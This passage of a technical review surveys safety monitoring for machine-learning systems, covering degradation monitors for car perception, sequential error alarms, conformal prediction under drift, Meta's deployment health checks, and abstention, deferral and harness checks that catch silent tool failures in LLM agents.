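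Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, since some unusual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones cause errors. Even accuracy can be the wrong target for a car. In the road tests, the share of lost objects poorly predicted which faults made the car fail.

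### Adjusting the detector's own cutoff

An object detector also has an internal cutoff, the confidence a box needs before the detector reports it. Degradation lowers confidence, so a cutoff chosen on clean images discards many correct boxes. Becker, Weiss and Hübner built a monitor that adjusts this cutoff for each image (*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, 2026).

The researchers tested a small person detector on labeled photographs with 17 kinds of degradation. For each kind, they measured how the numbers of detected people and false boxes changed with the detector's confidence cutoff. They trained a second network to predict those curves from the detector's internal features for an image. The system then used the cutoff with the best predicted F1 score for that image, which penalizes both missed people and false boxes. The table compares this method with a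 cutoff of 0.26 chosen on clean images and a single lower cutoff of 0.175 for all images.

| Condition | Cutoff of 0.26 | Cutoff of 0.175 | Adaptive cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-like blur | 0.518 | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| Pixelation | 0.354 | 0.378 | 0.410 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.441 | 0.476 | 0.484 |
| Fog | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.806 |
| Clean | 0.862 | 0.847 | 0.859 |
| Average of all 18 conditions | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.660 |

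The adaptive cutoff improved results in 14 of the 18 conditions, but about two thirds of the average gain came from using a lower cutoff everywhere. It raised the share of people detected from 51% to 57%, but also more than doubled the number of false boxes, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. A car that brakes for every false box would brake needlessly much more often.

The monitor's adjustment failed in fog because the detector still worked well there. The best cutoff for fog was 0.28, close to the original, but the monitor lowered it to 0.22 on average, and the additional false boxes outweighed the extra detections.

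Becker and colleagues also tested monitors on a kind of degradation left out of their training data, repeating this for three kinds. With Gaussian noise left out, the F1 gain was 0.042, almost the same as with it included, probably because other kinds of noise remained in the training data. With glass-like blur left out, the gain halved to 0.032, slightly less than the gain from a single lower cutoff. Glass-like blur works best with a cutoff of 0.08 and the other blurs with 0.17 to 0.19, so examples of the other blurs were a poor guide to the right cutoff for glass-like blur. With fog left out, the F1 loss was slightly larger than with fog included.

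The predictions were less reliable for limiting false boxes. With a limit of 0.1 false boxes per image, the system exceeded it in about 10 of 18 conditions. Correcting the predictions with labeled validation images removed these violations on the test set, and recall was still 2 percentage points higher than with a fixed cutoff strict enough for every condition. The correction may not hold for new kinds of degradation.

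### Monitors that track error itself

If true answers arrive after the model has acted, a monitor can use the error rate directly, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. An engineer who runs a fresh test with a 5% false alarm rate every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solved this with confidence bounds that hold at all times at once. Their monitor calculates an upper bound on the model's error on healthy data and a lower bound on its average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when

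lower bound since deployment > upper bound on healthy data + tolerance

The tolerance is the rise in error the operator will accept. If the true average error never rises by more than this, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm stays below a level the operator chose, however long it runs and however the data drift. In a simulation, an ordinary statistical bound exceeded its intended 10% error rate when it was recalculated repeatedly, while the sequential bound stayed within that rate.

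The method also ignores harmless changes. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of fog to images. The model returned a set of possible labels that should include the right one about 90% of the time, and they allowed that rate to drop by a further 5 points before the alarm should sound. Only the densest fog consistently triggered it. With handwritten digits, the only corruption that consistently triggered the alarm was shifting the digit, which looks harmless to a person but caused the network to make many errors.

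The guarantee covers false alarms, but the alarm can still miss degradation beyond the tolerance. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 healthy examples gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would trigger only if the lower bound on the model's current error exceeded 17.5%. A model whose error rose to 16% would exceed the tolerance but would probably never trigger the alarm.

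Averaging since deployment also delays the alarm after a long healthy period. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 333 cases to pass 15%, and after 10,000 healthy cases it would take 3,333. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar remedy, which starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average time between false alarms.

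*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses another approach, testing by betting. The monitor places imaginary bets that the error is above its limit, at odds that give no expected profit if it isn't. If the error stays within the limit, the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 5%, so reaching that sum is good evidence of a violation. All these methods detect larger rises in error more easily. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for its own method that the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the rise.

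### Error monitoring with few labels

Collecting true labels for every case is often too expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* therefore uses a second model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the deployed model is wrong on 12% of cases. On the few cases with true labels, they imply an error rate of 13%, but the actual rate is 18%. The monitor adds the 5-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error rate of 17%.

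In the experiments, each time step had one case with a true label and 15 without. The table shows when the true average error crossed its limit and when each monitor raised an alarm. The label-free monitor comes from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

| | Images with growing noise | Questions to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error crossed the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with true and machine labels | About step 760 | About step 500 |
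| Alarm with true labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |
| Alarm without true labels | None during the test | Not reported |

Machine labels shortened the delay by 20% for the images and 12% for the questions, but the language model still answered about 3,500 questions between the crossing and the alarm. Using GPT-4.1, a stronger labeling model, brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The standard setting allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay.

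*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a larger benefit on the task of predicting forest types from map data. A monitor that used occasional labels and a model of the likely errors raised the alarm much sooner than one that used labels alone.

### Cross-checks between modules

A car usually gets no true labels while driving, but it can compare its sensors' outputs. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) added 18 cross-checks to Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator. Every 0.3 seconds, the checks compared the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and sensor fusion in pairs. For each pair, one check compared the number of objects in the area both could see, another looked for position differences of 2.5 meters or more, and a third compared object types.

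A failed check means that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. If the camera disagrees with the radar and the lidar while those two agree with each other, the camera is most likely at fault. The team's best method for locating faults weighed all the results by probability. It correctly classified 93% of possible faults as present or absent, compared with 85% for blaming both sides of every failed check. Both figures are high partly because most possible faults are absent at any moment, and the probability method still missed about a third of the real faults. For detecting whether anything was wrong, an alarm on any failed check was right 89% of the time. The probability method was right only 77% of the time because it sometimes dismissed a failed check as a false alarm.

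In a separate scenario, the radar detected a deer crossing the road but the camera didn't. The alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was traveling at 8.4 meters per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten repetitions in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds, with no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues calculated that the car could have stopped, but they didn't connect the alarm to the brakes.

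In the same scenario, the deer left the radar's field of view as the car approached. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm switched off for a few meters of travel, until the radar detected the deer again.

### Too many alarms

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. At the Texas City refinery, only one high-level alarm sounded before the explosion, and operators were used to running above the level that triggered it. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or turn off a monitor that gives many false alarms. A manufacturer can also make an alarm less noticeable, as Tesla did with its "FSD Degraded" alert.

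*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of setting alarm thresholds. Meta releases each software change to a small group of servers first. Automated health checks compare measures such as error rates with a threshold, and a failed check usually reverses the change. The company found that false alarms were the biggest burden in running these checks. Each one delayed a release, and engineers stopped investigating checks that often failed without cause.

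KL and colleagues trace the false alarms to thresholds tighter than ordinary variation, groups of servers too small for a stable measurement, and faults in other teams' services. Good thresholds also went out of date as the services changed. Meta built a tool that replays a proposed check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, because loosening every noisy check would have let real faults through. An engineer can see how many past faults a new threshold would have caught, and how many false alarms it would have raised, before adopting it.

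Over one year, Meta's program of measurement, better defaults and tuning reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that Meta's own estimate of the rate was about half a percentage point too low. KL and colleagues don't report a comparable rate for missed faults, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better checks and how much from looser ones. Most teams never changed the default check, so improving the defaults had more effect overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

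### Fixed, moving and simultaneous references

Alarms set against a fixed reference go off for seasonal changes, while those set against a moving reference can miss slow drift because the reference drifts too. Meta often avoids both problems by comparing updated servers with unchanged ones at the same moment. An evening traffic surge affects both groups and cancels out, but a fault in the update affects only the updated servers. KL and colleagues report that such comparisons work better than fixed limits for slow faults and for measures that vary with traffic.

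A carmaker could similarly compare one car's camera with those of other cars on the same road and day. Fog would affect all the cameras, so the comparison would cancel it out but still reveal mud on a single lens. Like peer comparison among LLM agents, it would miss a fault that every car shared, such as one caused by a bad software update.

### Graded levels and separate levels for clearing an alarm

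Aher's health score has three levels: healthy at 0.9 or above, degraded from 0.6 up to 0.9, and critical below 0.6. Meta is extending its checks to report how badly and how widely a measure exceeded its threshold. Under the cost rule, graded alarms like these can help because a false alarm does less harm when the response is mild, so that response can have a lower cutoff.

In the nine-reading example, suppose the car can also slow down slightly, which does a tenth as much harm as a full false alarm and prevents half the harm of a miss. The plan with the least total harm slows the car in 98% of degraded periods and 17% of healthy ones, and raises the full alarm in only 5% of healthy ones. Total harm is about 13% lower than with a single cutoff.

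An alarm can also use one level to switch on and another to switch off. Suppose a lens has a true health of 0.8 and each reading has random noise of 0.05. With one reading a second and a single cutoff at 0.8, the warning would switch on or off about 30 times a minute. If it switched off only above 0.9, it would change fewer than three times a minute, but it might stay on for a while after the lens had partly recovered. Neither Aher nor Vardal and colleagues tested this design. Holding the alarm for a few seconds might also have covered the gap in the deer scenario.

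### Detection scores and reduced harm

Most of these studies measured how well the alarm worked, and few measured whether it prevented harm.

| Design | What the researchers measured | Evidence of reduced harm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-health score (Aher) | Lead before the detector failed | None |
| Accuracy-based levels (Vardal and colleagues) | Share of images at the right level | None |
| Adaptive detector cutoff (Becker and colleagues) | People detected and false boxes in photographs | Fewer missed people, more false boxes, no driving test |
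| Sequential error monitors | Delay and false alarms | None |
| Cross-checks (Antonante and colleagues) | Faults identified and warning time | Calculated stopping time in one simulated scenario |
| Health checks (KL and colleagues) | False positive rate in daily use | Prevented incidents reported, without a count |

Meta's checks are the only design in the table with a record of stopping faults in daily operation, but KL and colleagues don't compare releases with and without them. *MeshHeal* tested the benefit of its peer comparison more directly, by measuring the whole network's accuracy after it had isolated the degraded agents. An equivalent test of the driving monitors would connect the alarm to the car's speed or brakes and count collisions and unnecessary stops with and without the alarm.

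## Evidence on abstention, deferral and fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if a safer response follows it. The system can abstain, defer the case to a person or a stronger model, or fall back to a reduced mode of operation. Each option has drawbacks, so the system needs a rule for when to use it.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970. If an error costs *E*, abstaining costs *A* and an answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, then answering costs *pE* on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

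*p* > *A* / *E*

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 20 and a deferral carries a penalty of 2. Deferring is then better when the chance of error is above 10%, so the system answers whenever its confidence is 90% or more. An answer at 93% confidence should incur an average penalty of 1.4, less than a deferral. Now suppose dirt on the lens means that answers given at 93% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Their average penalty is 6, three times that of deferring, but the system keeps answering because its reported confidence is still above 90%.

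A stricter cutoff solves this if confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the ranking has also broken down, as it partly did under heavy cloud in the satellite tests, no cutoff helps much, and the choice is roughly between deferring everything and deferring nothing.

The expected loss from deferring a case depends on who reviews it. Suppose handling a deferred case adds a loss of 1 and a wrong answer adds a loss of 20. If a human reviewer gets 5% of deferred cases wrong, the expected loss per deferral is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. If the reviewer sees the same smeared image as the model and gets 20% wrong, the expected loss rises to 5, and the system should answer whenever its actual probability of being correct is above 75%. Degradation can therefore make deferral less useful at the same time as it makes the model's confidence misleading.

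### Conformal methods

Chow's rule needs the true chance of error, whereas conformal methods choose a cutoff from past cases with known answers. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the standard version. It scores each past case by how badly the right answer fitted the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. With 99 past cases and a target error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.

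For a new image, the system lists every label whose score is within the cutoff. The correct label's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the old and new scores, so the list contains the correct label 90% of the time. The car can drive on if the list contains only "empty road", and can slow down or defer if it also contains "pedestrian".

This works even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated, but the past and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A lens that gets dirty after the calibration breaks this assumption.

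The 10% also applies to all lists, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose 800 of 1,000 lists contain a single label and the system acts only on those. If all 100 errors fall among them, the error rate on its answers is 12.5%. (Papers on conformal methods call the share of lists with the right answer "coverage", which differs from coverage in the sense of the share of inputs a system answers.)

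### Adjusting the cutoff as data drift

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for data that change over time. After each prediction, the method learns whether the list contained the right answer and updates the error level it uses to choose the next cutoff:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here *α* is the target error rate, *α*ₜ is the current level, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used a step size *γ* of 0.005. With a 10% target, an error lowers the level by 0.0045, which lengthens the next lists, and a correct list raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore holds steady when one list in ten is wrong.

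The average error rate provably approaches the target however the data change. If the level starts at 10%, the average after *T* predictions is within 181/*T* of the target, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

In Gibbs and Candès's test on stock prices, a fixed cutoff failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's error rate stayed within the range expected by chance. They measured the error rate over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so a bad month would barely change it.

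A fixed cutoff can also become too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of cost limits for AI agents, calibrated a cutoff on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The resulting bounds held 98.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. An adaptive cutoff brought the figure back to 90.0%.

### What a long-run average hides

A system that errs on half of 250 consecutive images and on 9% of the other 9,750 has an average error rate of about 10%. A car could drive through a fog bank during those 250 images. A method can also average 10% when the lists of labels it produces are useless. If it lists every possible label nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, its error rate is exactly 10%.

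El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, therefore also report the largest deviation from the target in any window of 100 or 250 predictions. In the fog example, that deviation is 40 points over 250 predictions. They also simulated sudden changes in the average or spread of a forecast's errors and measured how long the method took to recover. Most recoveries took between 100 and 240 steps, partly because the measure averaged over 100 steps. These results may be optimistic, since El Halabi and Brandt chose the best step size for each setting after seeing the results.

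Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, saw the same pattern in real data, including electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis. With existing adaptive methods, the proportion of correct intervals fell sharply after a change and recovered gradually, partly because these methods keep prediction errors from a model that has since been updated. Jun and Ohn's method recalculates all recent errors with the current model, which kept the proportion nearly constant. It is practical only for certain kinds of regression, where the recalculation takes little computation.

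Controlling the average error rate too tightly causes a different problem. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) starts from an ideal system whose chance of error is always exactly 10%. Over 10,000 independent predictions, luck alone gives its error count a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method with a fixed step keeps the error count within about 181 of the target, however long it runs. The ideal system's standard deviation reaches that limit after about 364,000 predictions. To stay within the limit, the adaptive method has to make some lists longer or shorter than they should be, even when nothing has drifted.

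Gui and colleagues prove that if the permitted deviation of the average shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, a method can satisfy the limit on any data and still match ordinary conformal prediction's rate of error on stable data. No method can do both under a stricter limit. Their solution uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the average is about to break the limit.

### Dependence on feedback

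All these adaptive methods need feedback on whether their earlier predictions were right. With a delay of 40 steps, El Halabi and Brandt's version effectively runs 40 separate sequences, each updated on every fortieth outcome. This makes the guaranteed bound 40 times wider. After 10,000 predictions it is 72 points, which rules out very little.

In the simulations, longer delays made the drop after a sudden change deeper but not always longer. After the largest change in the average, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, possibly because the step size chosen for the longer delay was larger. Delay had no effect when forecast errors were independent, but it mattered when past errors helped predict the next ones, because that information could be out of date by the time the feedback arrived.

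Feedback can also be missing or wrong. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that lose some feedback because they can't track every prediction awaiting its outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee assumes ideal feedback. If a faulty check reports every list as correct, the update keeps shortening the lists.

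A system that defers hard cases often learns the right answer only for those cases. If a car's camera confidently misses a pedestrian, the system reports an empty road and nobody checks. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation using a system that can either give a list of labels or ask for the true label, but never both.

Their method asks for the true label on randomly chosen inputs, regardless of the model's confidence. Each label shows which cutoffs would have worked for that input, and the random choice makes the checked inputs representative of the whole stream, including confident mistakes. In a stream of *T* inputs, the method asks for labels on an expected fraction *T*^(−1/3), which is 1% when *T* is one million. Its expected error rate approaches the target at the same rate, though this guarantee is again an average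 over the whole stream. A system that defers only its least confident cases could also defer a few at random, so that its checks cover confident mistakes too.

### Model cascades with corrupted images

In a model cascade, a small model answers the easy inputs and passes the rest to a larger one. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tests one cascade on CIFAR-10 and another on the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100, using image sequences with gradually changing blur, noise, weather effects or brightness. The small model classifies an image itself if its confidence is at least 70%.

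| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, changing | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images the small model kept | 49.5% | 61–66% | 21.3% | 38–41% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 92.2% | 80–85% | 74.4% | 51–59% |

The small model therefore kept 12 to 20 more images in every 100 as the cascade became less accurate. Mitra and colleagues don't count how many of those images the large model would have classified correctly, so the exact number of wrongly kept images is unknown. An operator tracking only computing costs would see them fall. The cascade's answers also changed less often from frame to frame, which could look like stability.

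In a separate test that added fixed levels of noise to CIFAR-10 images, the large model remained useful. At the mildest level it classified 84% correctly, compared with 67% for the small model. But confidence became a much poorer guide to which images to pass on, and the cascade lost about 19 points of accuracy that better deferral could have recovered. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models to below 10% accuracy, so even perfect deferral would have helped little. Engineers should therefore test the receiving model, too, on degraded inputs.

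### Checks that prove a tool's answer wrong

An LLM agent can abstain when a tool's result looks wrong, but a silent tool failure often gives it no reason to. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tests three possible remedies separately: evidence of a fault, permission to abstain, and software that withholds the faulty result.

The evidence comes from invariants, which are properties that any correct response must have. For a count with filters, the main one is

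records that match + records that fail only the last filter = records without the last filter

Suppose a catalog has 120 tumor samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A correct service returns 90 for "tumor, passed" and 30 for "tumor, not passed", which add up to 120. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 for both, and the check fails because the sum is 240. The harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, sends the extra queries itself and repeats the check for each filter.

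The researchers gave agents 36 counting tasks on a catalog of 400 records, with six types of fault that repeated on every call. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for seven open models and three models from OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6.

| Safeguard | Open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
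| Permission to abstain, no evidence | 73.3 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Warning that the check failed | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A warning alone barely helped the open models, although their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

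Permission had almost no effect without evidence, because nothing in the response showed that it was wrong. A second language model acting as a judge had the same limitation. When the harness blocked every result the judge flagged, 70.8% of answers were still wrong if the judge did not have the results of the extra queries, compared with 6.1% if it did.

Withholding the count worked for every model, but the agents mostly abstained instead of finding the right answer. The open models answered "cannot be determined" in about 96% of faulty runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Withholding the count did not reduce accuracy when the tools worked.

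Some faults also pass the check. For example, a service that matches only the beginning of a word can return wrong counts that still add up. On six new types of fault, the harness reduced the rate of wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A more informative error can restore the correct answer. The researchers found that 10 of 15 public research services ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name. For example, ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. They then gave the open models documentation with one wrong filter name for nine of these services. The agents answered 89.8% of the questions wrongly and 3.5% correctly.

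When the harness rejected filter names missing from the service's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose to 70.8%. The rejection message listed the permitted names, so an agent could often fix its query. As in *SilentProbe*, software that enforced a published rule made a silent failure visible.

### Benchmarks of LLM abstention

In other tests, the gap is in the question itself, so a model could in principle notice it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a response as an abstention only if the model says it doesn't know, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question.

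*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people who represent themselves in court, summarizes evidence that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average and that making models larger helped little. It also cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed values for missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which facts matter in a legal case may leave one out and have no way to spot the model's assumption. These figures come from 2025 models, and current ones may abstain at different rates.

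A model can detect a problem and still fail to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. The agents that reported a suspect count with low confidence behaved similarly. Changing how such models respond to uncertainty may help more than improving detection.

A benchmark that contains only unanswerable questions can't distinguish good judgment from general caution. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) addresses this by removing one necessary example from solvable language puzzles, so each unanswerable puzzle has a nearly identical solvable version. If a model abstained on 40% of the unanswerable puzzles and 35% of the solvable ones, it would mostly be reacting to difficulty.

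### Reduced function in pedestrian detection

A car can't always abstain, because stopping suddenly or handing over control may be dangerous too. Kees and colleagues designed a fallback that keeps their pedestrian detector running but makes it more cautious when the image is poor. Twelve measures, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, describe each image. A second network then calculates *L*, the log-likelihood of those values given the training images. The detector's confidence cutoff is

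cutoff = ½ tanh(0.15 (*L* − 33)) + ½, but no more than 0.7

A typical image has an *L* of about 33 and gets a cutoff of 0.5. At an *L* of 23 the cutoff is only 0.05, so the detector reports almost anything that might be a pedestrian. Kees and colleagues compared this varying cutoff with a fixed one of 0.7.

| | YOLO, fixed | YOLO, adjusted | DETR, fixed | DETR, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall per image | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.605 | 0.627 |
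| Average precision per image | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

With YOLO, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25, but the detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians. The comparison also doesn't show how much the image-quality monitor contributed. About half of ordinary images get a cutoff of 0.5 or lower, so a single lower cutoff for all images might have achieved much of the gain, as it did in Becker and colleagues' test of a person detector. Because the monitor scores the whole image, it may miss a small smear that covers a pedestrian.

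Kees and colleagues acknowledge that a completely corrupted image would make the detector always report a pedestrian, so the car would never start. They relate this to the paradox that the safest automated vehicle is one that doesn't drive.

### Who receives the deferred case

A driver needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. In Antonante and colleagues' deer simulation, the alarm would have left a driver about 6 seconds to react, but the car was traveling at only about 19 mph. At 70 mph, a driver who needs 5 seconds to take over travels 156 meters before doing so. In the Tesla crashes where FSD gave an alert only just before impact, handing over control could hardly have helped.

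A person who reviews an LLM agent's work may have more time but too many cases to check. In the study of silent API failures, the judge with access to the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of healthy ones. If 2% of 1,000 runs were faulty, a reviewer would receive about 153 flagged runs, only 16 or 17 of them faulty. Meta's engineers stopped investigating health checks that often failed without cause, and reviewers who get this many false alarms might also stop investigating them.

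Degradation can also produce many deferrals at once. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and normally defers 5% of them to reviewers who can check 100 a day. If a fault raises the deferral rate to 15%, a backlog grows by 50 cases a day and reaches a week's work after two weeks. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend a third less time on each case and would probably miss more errors. A system that defers more under degradation therefore needs spare reviewing capacity or a fallback that doesn't depend on people.

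### Whether abstention reduces harm or moves it

Abstention may only move the harm to someone else, or avoid errors by making the system useless. The second problem occurred with the GPT-5.6 models. When they were told to run the count check themselves, wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, a loss that the error rate alone would not show.

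Reporting coverage and harm together answers much of this objection. The next table reports both for the open models, with a fault in 25% of tasks. The last two columns apply Chow's costs, set at 20 for an error and either 2 or 10 for an abstention. In the "automatic repair" method, the harness recalculates a suspect count in another way.

| Method | Tasks answered | Answers that were wrong | Cost per 100 tasks, abstention at 2 | Cost per 100 tasks, abstention at 10 |
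|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90% | 24.6% | 463 | 543 |
| Judge that only advises | 91% | 24.0% | 455 | 527 |
| Harness withholds the count | 67% | 3.3% | 110 | 374 |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% | 102 | 262 |

Automatic repair looks best in these results, which cover the faults it was designed for. On 216 tasks with new types of fault, it gave 102 wrong answers, and 49 of its repairs were wrong but marked as verified. Withholding gave 53 wrong answers and 122 abstentions. With a penalty of 2 per abstention, withholding had a much lower total penalty, at 1,304 compared with 2,110. With a penalty of 10 per abstention, the totals were close, at 2,280 and 2,390.

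Testing the objection that abstention moves harm requires counting the outcomes of deferred cases too. If each abstention in the table went to a reviewer who cost 1 and got 20% of cases wrong, each abstention would cost 5. The total cost per 100 tasks would then be 209 with withholding and 493 with no safeguard. Withholding would move some of the harm to the reviewer's decisions, but the total would still be less than half as large as with no safeguard.
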